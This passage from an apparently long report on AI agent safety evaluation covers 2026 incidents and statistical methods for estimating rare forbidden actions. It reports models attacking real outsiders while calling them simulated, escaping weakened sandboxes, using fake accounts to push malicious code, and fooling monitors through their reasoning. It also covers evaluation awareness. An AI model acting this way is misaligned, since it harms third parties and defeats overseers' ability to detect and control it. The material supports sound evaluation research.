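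In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Even a sincere estimate of 5% would not have excused proceeding, just as believing there is a one-in-twenty chance that a gun is loaded does not excuse pointing it at a stranger. This is why Anthropic counts recklessness as a separate fault from bias.

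September's findings also give less reason for optimism about newer models. When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Mythos 5 had behaved worse than Opus 4.7, despite being newer. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

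Anthropic still says that the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that no model pursued any goal beyond its task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the internet access. It calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since all four occurred in one vendor's tests.

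The open connection doesn't account for why one model investigated its surroundings while another explained away the evidence. The challenges also differed, so the incidents are not a clean comparison of models. A forecaster who knew about the connection would still have needed to know how each model handled doubt about whether its surroundings were real.

Anthropic has hired METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. The first agreement was for eight weeks and can be extended. Two other METR publications from the same autumn are easily confused with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August document. METR's report of 5 November covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express'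 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

### Whether belief governs action

If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting the belief should stop them. Anthropic tried this by editing the transcripts before restarting the models. In Mythos 5's transcripts, it added technical signs that the network was real, just before the point where the model committed to its plan. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead with an action outside its sandbox in about 45%, roughly the same as before.

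A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The internal model's behavior depended much more on what it believed. Anthropic wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model backed off every time when the opening stated that the situation was real, 14% of the time when the opening was neutral, and never when the opening stated that the situation was simulated. Words placed in a model's own reasoning are probably more persuasive than evidence it has to interpret, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary change in belief.

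Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project during AISI's July tests is further evidence about the same model. AISI had been unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Kumari's summary of the findings in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model continued the attack even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm, and its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. In replays from one point in the run, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

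It is unclear why telling the model the truth stopped it in one case but not the other. The wording and timing differed. It may also be easier to put a network host out of scope than a person who is already arguing with the agent about its code. Whatever the reason, Mythos 5's false beliefs cannot explain everything it did.

Training may have made those beliefs more likely. Most training environments are simulations, so "this is a simulation" is usually the right answer there, and a model may fall back on it when in doubt. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, concentrated in tasks on mock websites and applications, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The model was right about its surroundings each time, but the habit is dangerous in an agent that can't always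 tell a simulation from the real world.

### Detecting that a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Evaluators worry about it mainly because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

The simplest way to measure whether a model believes its surroundings are real is to read its reasoning, usually with another model's help, and count the runs in which it mentions being tested. By October 2025 such remarks were common enough to spoil some tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaves out the full results of scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often said it recognised these as tests. Anthropic expected that it also recognised them in other runs without saying so, and did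 not trust the results to show what it would do in a real emergency.

A weakness of counting a model's remarks about being tested is that the way it talks can change while its suspicions stay the same. According to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

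A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the run as a simulation too. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. These carry information that may never appear in the model's output. Anthropic uses two tools to read them. One turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a particular word, such as "probably".

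Anthropic used both tools to look for hidden doubt about the simulation in the PyPI run. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool's output described something as real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in such passages, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the first tool sometimes produces false descriptions and the second gives only a score for a single word.

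Researchers can use the same approach to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. According to remio, a software company's blog, one of Anthropic's system cards reports internal signs of such suspicion in 29% of cases, and the model did not mention it in most of them. The signs were most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, which are among the situations where evaluators most need an honest answer.

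Finding a suspicion doesn't show that it affects behaviour. To test that, researchers can try to remove it. Anthropic does this with Mythos models, according to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*: it suppresses the internal signs of awareness and studies what changes. A common technique of this kind starts by averaging a model's activations over texts that look like tests and over texts that look like real use. The difference between the averages, $v$, serves as a rough direction for "this is a test". During a run, researchers replace each activation $h$ with

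$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the model then misbehaves more often, the suspicion was probably restraining it. The researchers also have to try random directions of the same size, because any disturbance to a model's activations can change what it does. A result of no change is ambiguous, since $v$ may have captured the vocabulary of tests without the belief itself.

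### From a test's rate to a rate in deployment

The rate of misbehaviour in a test is an average over what the agent believed in different runs. Let $w_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test runs in which the agent thinks its surroundings are simulated. Let $r_S$ be the rate of harmful actions in those runs and $r_R$ the rate in runs where it thinks they are real. Then

$$p_{\text{test}} = w_{\text{test}}\, r_S + (1-w_{\text{test}})\, r_R.$$

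If $r_S$ and $r_R$ are the same in deployment and only the share of beliefs changes, to $w_{\text{dep}}$, the test is wrong by

$$p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{dep}} = (w_{\text{test}} - w_{\text{dep}})(r_S - r_R).$$

The error disappears if the agent suspects a simulation equally often in both places, or if the suspicion doesn't change what it does.

Tests can understate or overstate how often an agent will act harmfully in deployment, depending on how it behaves when it suspects a simulation. An agent might suspect a simulation in 60% of test runs and 5% of real ones. If it behaves well when it thinks someone is grading it, taking harmful actions in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others, its overall rate of harmful actions will be 4.6% in testing and 9.6% in deployment. If instead it is careless when it thinks nothing is real, taking harmful actions in 40% of those runs and 1% of the others,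 the overall rate will be 24% in testing and 3% in deployment.

Anthropic found the second pattern in its simulated capture-the-flag exercises. In about three-quarters of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

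This would suggest that the models are harmless in the real world only if they can recognise it. Mythos 5 encountered real companies and a real registry over more than a thousand actions and kept calling them a simulation. For an agent like that, $w_{\text{dep}}$ can be high on the occasions that matter most, so a high rate in a simulation deserves to be taken seriously.

An evaluator who wants to reweight $r_S$ and $r_R$ for deployment can't reliably estimate them by sorting test runs by what the agent said it believed, because the agent may suspect a test without saying so. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 29 runs out of 100 but says so in only nine, and misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it has no suspicion and in none of the others. The misbehavior rate in the 91 runs without any remark will be 7.8%, which understates the true $r_R$ of 10%. The runs also differ in other ways, since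 the scenarios that arouse suspicion tend to be the extreme ones.

A result of zero can be even harder to interpret. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested, but mentioned increasing evaluation awareness when discussing the limits of its methods. If a model suspected a test in nearly every run, we could learn a good deal about $r_S$ from the absence of sabotage, but almost nothing about $r_R$.

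Evaluators can also try to make an agent's beliefs match between testing and deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose trajectories none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A model that can't distinguish them might still suspect a test in both settings, but $w_{\text{test}}$ and $w_{\text{dep}}$ would then be about equal, so the error would be small. The paper still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

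Some evidence supports the reply that awareness often leaves behaviour unchanged. Technical signs that its surroundings were real greatly changed what Mythos 5 said about them but hardly changed what it did, so $r_S$ and $r_R$ were close together. That makes the test result easier to carry over to deployment, though it is bad news about the model. But the internal model's behaviour did depend on its stated belief, so we can't assume the reply holds for an untested model.

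Recent models appear to behave much better than earlier ones, which makes it more urgent to know whether they believe their surroundings are real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models knowing they are being evaluated.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show why the two are hard to separate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These rates also depend heavily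 on the test, since Mythos 5.1 had made no escape attempts in Anthropic's September simulations. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

One comparison favours training as the explanation. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had an almost identical escape rate, 3.3%. If suspicion were the main thing preventing escapes, Opus 5.5 should have escaped more often. However, the comparison counts only suspicions the models voiced.

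## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur

An evaluator who runs an agent 1,000 times and sees nothing forbidden has learned something about the rate of forbidden actions, but less than a clean record seems to promise. If each run goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

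$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 failures in 100,000 deployed runs.

Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 test runs without a failure. If each run lasts a day, that is more than 800 years of agent time, though many runs can happen in parallel. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in 100,000 deployed runs is below 1% needs about 30 million test runs without a failure.

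The bound also doesn't account for what the evaluator knew beforehand. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect about 100 failures in 100,000 runs. They might expect far fewer if they had already seen a dozen similar models behave well, but most of that confidence would come from the other models.

Reviewers can miss failures too. If they catch a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. For example, if a monitor catches half of all failures and flags none in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four break-ins, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

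Rare failures at ordinary work are just as hard to count. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. It included too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

### Nine runs out of 43

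Some agents attacked outsiders in AISI's July test, so an evaluator can count actual failures. AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a count that Anthropic confirmed in October.

The observed rate is $\hat{p} = 9/43$, or 21%. A standard 95% interval for a rate, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

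which gives 11% to 35% for Mythos 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with one run in 35, it gives 0.5% to 14.5%. The other five models had no such runs in 44, so the upper bound for them is about 7%, if one treats them as a single model.

All these calculations assume the runs were independent, but they weren't. Later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that one agent also wrote rules asking the others to post any solutions they found and not to exhaust a shared usage limit.

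Runs that influence each other contain less information than the same number of separate ones. If they fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the runs within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With hypothetical values of five runs per group and $\rho = 0.5$, the 43 runs would provide as much information as about 14 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 7% and 47%.

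A wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but 21% is still an estimate of a single underlying rate, and there may not be one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 43 runs took place before any agent had left anything on GitHub, and that one of those went out of scope, compared with eight of the 23 later runs. The rate would be 5% on an untouched internet and 35% on one where other agents had been active. An evaluator who removed everything the agents had left after each run would see a rate near 5%, while a company that launched thousands of agents at once might see 35% or more, so 21% would be a poor prediction for both.

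The misconfigured prompts create the same problem, since only some agents received them. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem worse, because one agent took most of the 19 actions during a single sustained line of activity.

### Common situations and unusual ones

An overall rate is an average over the situations an agent gets into. If $s$ stands for a situation and $F$, as before, for the set of trajectories that contain a forbidden action, then

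$$P(\tau \in F) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\tau \in F \mid s).$$

The first factor is how common the situation is, and the second is how often the behaviour follows once the agent is in it. With invented numbers, an agent that does office work might look like this:

| Situation | Share of runs | Chance of a forbidden action | Expected cases in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable | 98.99% | 0.001% | 1 |
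| The task is impossible, but the agent can report this and stop | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| The task is impossible, the agent cannot stop, and a forbidden route is open | 0.01% | 90% | 9 |
| All runs | 100% | 0.015% | 15 |

At a rate of 15 cases in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs would show no misbehaviour 86% of the time. But more than half of those cases come from the third situation, where the agent is almost certain to misbehave, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never including that situation.

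The overall rate can also change a lot when the agent stays the same. If a customer's faulty software puts 1% of runs into the third situation instead of 0.01%, the expected number of cases rises from 15 to about 900. The developer's estimate may still have been accurate for the original mix of situations.

Evaluators need fewer runs if they estimate how common a situation is separately from how often the agent misbehaves in it. An evaluator who can recreate the third situation needs perhaps 20 runs to find that the agent nearly always misbehaves there, whereas waiting for the situation to occur takes 10,000 runs on average. The two kinds of rate can differ widely. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI incident. Evaluators have to use records of real use to estimate how common each situation is.

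Those records won't contain every situation. During their wartime codebreaking, I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 recorded runs include 40 kinds of situation that each occurred once, about 4% of future runs will involve a new kind. This gives the rough size of the unexamined part of the sum, but doesn't predict how the agent will behave there. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the runs into kinds.

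During a long run, an agent can encounter several situations, some of which it creates itself. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions in agents' trajectories. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in a long run, when the agent's context (the text it can take in at once) was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed other resources to continue. An evaluator who classified those runs only by their starting task would miss that the context was filling up, which seems to have mattered.

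### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a small chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small chances to forecast failures in deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. If three of 1,000 sampled answers show it, the probability is about 0.003. When the behaviour is one specific wording, researchers can skip the sampling and calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

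Next they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Far enough up the scale,

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

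which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the point where $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst query has a probability of one in 10,000. From the first probability to the second, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, $-\ln p$ falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. An ordinary test that took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

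The team can use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed some danger level, or the chance that at least one of $n$ answers shows the behaviour, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating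 is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The forecasts were more accurate about how common dangerous queries would be. When at most a handful of test queries could have crossed the danger level, they were off by a factor of about six on average (0.8 powers of ten), while the bell curve was off by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

In a further experiment, closer to agents' behaviour, the team wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked a model given each prompt to choose between two actions, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing that action were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases where no tested prompt had raised that probability above one half.

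These are good results for such a difficult problem, but the "actions" were answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues warn that such answers might not match what a model does when it responds freely. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection to question-and-answer tests in general, and argues that they do not measure how models tend to behave in real deployments.

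Several of the method's assumptions hold less well for long runs. The method needs an elicitation probability for each item, which for an agent means the chance that a given task in a given environment leads to a forbidden action. Measuring a chance of one in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of complete runs, each starting from an identical environment. Calculating the chance from the model's own probabilities would avoid this sampling, but it doesn't work for agents because they can reach the same forbidden result through countless trajectories, and the environment determines part of each one.

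The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries and left changes in their content to later work. But an agent's environment changes as websites, software and other agents change, and sometimes because of the agent's own actions.

The straight-line extrapolation is the weakest part of the method. It works when the worst test queries are milder versions of the worst deployment queries, so that danger increases smoothly from one to the next. In the office example above, the ten most dangerous of 1,000 test runs would probably all be impossible tasks with a way to stop. Their probabilities would be around 0.5%, which would not help predict the 90% that applies when the agent can't stop. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a similar jump, because an agent's options changed abruptly once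 it found the message board. Agents on the board also influenced each other, so multiplying their separate chances of not misbehaving would have been wrong.

An evaluator could get closer to the original method by treating each decision within a run as a query and sampling the agent's next action many times. This takes little compute for a single step, but it does not show how often agents reach that step. Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the largest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning, which would reduce the dependence on old test data. This may be the more promising use for agents, as long as someone can act on the warning before an irreversible step.

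### Multiplying milestones

For some dangerous tasks, evaluators want to know how often an agent would succeed if it tried, and the answer may be too low to measure directly. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed breaking such a task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and estimates the chance that it reaches the next. The chance of completing the whole task is then

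$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of passing milestone $i$ after passing all those before it.

If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 10,000 runs on average, so an evaluator who only ran the whole task would need many runs to see a single success. With 100 runs at each milestone, the evaluator would see about ten successes at each, enough to estimate the overall chance to within about a factor of two.

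When the agent never passed a milestone, Phuong's team brought in a human expert. At each step, the agent proposed several possible next actions, and the expert picked the first one that seemed to make progress. The team measured this help in bits, counting more bits the further down the list the expert went. They then converted the total into a probability of success, which halved with each bit.

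Researchers tested both techniques later that year on ten small computer tasks, using 100 repeats and OpenAI models of the time, mostly GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates agreed well with the true rates on nine of the ten tasks. When they accepted any route to the right final answer, the estimates were usually too low, and for seven tasks the true rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval.

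The milestone method underestimates how often agents succeed because most tasks have more than one solution. If an agent completes a task by the expected route 1% of the time and by some other route 4% of the time, the method counts only the 1%. A few tasks have a natural order, but someone fixing several faults in a program can take them in any order, and someone building a website can choose among dozens of tools.

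The choice of prepared states can also make the estimate wrong. On the one task where the estimate failed even under the strict rule, the agent completed 1% of full runs. The estimate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from the agent's own, mostly poor, solutions to the first, and 4.3% when it started from a solution that a person had written.

The expert technique did even worse, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. It counts one bit of help for a step even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, and each bit halves the estimated chance of success. Adding ten trivial steps to a task therefore divides the estimate by about 1,000, although it hardly affects the real chance.

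For out-of-scope actions, routes missing from the milestones are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Designers write milestones only for the routes they have thought of, which are roughly those within the intended action space. An agent that exploits an unknown flaw or persuades a stranger to help skips the milestones altogether. The method is therefore least reliable for out-of-scope successes, which have caused most of the trouble in 2026.

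The original method also estimates a zero chance of success when an agent fails every run at every milestone, and nobody should take that estimate literally. A newer paper, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), examines what can be proved from such a record about an agent that gets many attempts. The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing a task with $k$ milestones within $B$ attempts is about $Bp^k$, where $p$ is its chance of passing each milestone. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$, which can be far larger.

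Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent has failed all ten test runs at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case consistent with these results is an agent that passes each milestone about 8.8% of the time. The evaluator wants the chance of completing the task to stay below 1%. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the worst-case agent stays below that limit for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only ten if it keeps its progress.

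The number of clean test runs needed also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. For a task with four milestones, allowing 16 times as many attempts requires only about twice as many clean runs if progress always resets, but about 16 times as many if progress is permanent. An agent that saves notes, files and credentials as it goes is closer to the second case. Evaluators should therefore find out what survives a failure before deciding how many runs to do.

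The guarantee holds only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test does not check it. It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose that 1% of deployments contain a hidden advantage that lets the agent pass every milestone, and that the agent passes none without it. Tests on fresh deployments would show a 1% chance at each of two milestones. Multiplying these gives one in 10,000, but the true chance of passing both is one in 100. Notes left behind by another agent would be one such advantage. The theorem also assumes there are no alternative routes, so it shares the main weakness of the 2024 method.

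### Predicting success from a task's demands

An evaluator might avoid testing every new task by describing what it requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the ability to work out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Two of the scales rate how unusual a question is and how much work it combines, because both can distort results. A separate measure rates how easily someone could guess the answer.

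The team used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. They then gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on every scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task's demand on the second scale exceeds the system's ability.

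To make forecasts, they trained a small statistical program to predict success from a question's 19 ratings. They judged it by its AUROC, which is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Questions to predict | From the demand ratings | From a language model trained on the question text |
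|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings' main advantage is on unfamiliar material, where forecasters most need help. Predictions worsened more there for reasoning models than for others, and the score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the training data and a shortage of questions that the best models get wrong. Those models are now old, although Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page lists the research as published in Nature in April 2026.

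The method does not yet extend to out-of-scope actions. Few of its benchmarks require an agent to interact with a changing environment. Its scales measure how much ability a task requires, which is not enough to predict whether an agent will try to break into an outside system. That prediction requires other ratings, such as how tempting the forbidden route is and whether the agent has a legitimate way to stop.

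Zhou and colleagues left the study of propensities to others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took it up with their two-sided curve, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* proposes one general set of propensity scales so that researchers don't have to invent new ones for every problem. Both aim to predict how well a system performs a task. To forecast forbidden actions, researchers would need the same kind of ratings for environments, along with many recorded runs in which agents did and didn't take those actions.

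Demand ratings could still help indirectly by identifying tasks that an agent is likely to fail, since agents under test have often gone out of scope when stuck. The link is weak, because ImpossibleBench found more cheating on altered versions of easier tasks.

Even a good predictor would raise many false alarms about a rare behaviour. The office agent misbehaves in 15 of 100,000 runs. A predictor that flagged 90% of those runs beforehand and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 5,000 runs, of which 13 or 14 would contain a forbidden action. That is too few to justify blocking every flagged run, but a reviewer could watch only the flagged runs, instead of all 100,000, and still see most of the misbehaviour.

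## Realistic test environments, simulated and real

AISI gave its test agents access to the open internet in July 2026, and some of them attacked outsiders. It withheld internet access in Zero Energy, a harder network test whose results it published in December.

Zero Energy simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An agent starts on the network without a login and has to recover the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. From these results, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78% ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$).

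These runs don't show whether either model would attack a company outside the exercise, because neither could reach one. Cutting off the internet removes such attacks from the actual action space $A_t$, so an evaluator who might want to measure their frequency would record none, even from an agent that would attack outsiders at every opportunity.

With an open connection, agents can take those actions, but every attack the evaluator observes is real. If the runs are independent and attacks are fairly rare, an estimate of the attack rate based on $k$ attacks has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. To know the rate to within about 20%, an evaluator would have to let agents attack real people or companies about 25 times.

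A sealed network can also be less controlled than its designers think. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Blocking an agent's actions does not necessarily hide who is testing it. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox worked out that it was running at AISI, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place, although AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

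Evaluators can partly avoid this trade-off by simulating the outside world as well, so that an agent can attack it without hurting anyone. They can also use the real world for a few tasks in which an agent is unlikely to do much damage, and examine each run closely.

### A simulated internet for GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it on a simulated internet. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install or build on. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

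OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model received a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The model worked on a machine that someone seemed to have accidentally left connected to the internet, but the machine could not reach any real network. Other language models wrote the response to every command the model gave, including commands to open a web page or run a program.

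Simulating a test environment with a language model can give an agent more options than building the environment by hand. A programmer who builds a mock code-sharing site decides what visitors can do there, so an agent can take only the out-of-scope actions that the programmer foresaw or left open by mistake. A language model can improvise a response to almost any command, so the agent's options can be nearly as open-ended as on the real internet, although the responses may be less accurate.

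AISI published its results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. As in July, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

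The system card, which OpenAI published 25 days earlier, gives a lower rate for what appears to be the same kind of test. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Neither publication explains how these figures relate to the 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from different runs or instructions.

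Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind the later percentages, 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They could come from 14 and three attacks in 48 runs each, or from 28 and six in 96. With 48 runs per model, the 95% intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would still be more likely to attack, but it would be unclear whether by a factor of two or ten. The system card's figures are more precise, at 9% to 15% without the explicit limit and 0.1% to 1.4% with it.

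The 30-fold drop suggests that many of the attacks depended on what the instructions left unspecified. But in a subset of runs especially likely to lead out of scope, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time and still often attacked targets on the simulated internet. It also often tried to ask the user for permission (81%). It received only an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in some cases went ahead on that basis (27%), sometimes after noting that the message was automatic.

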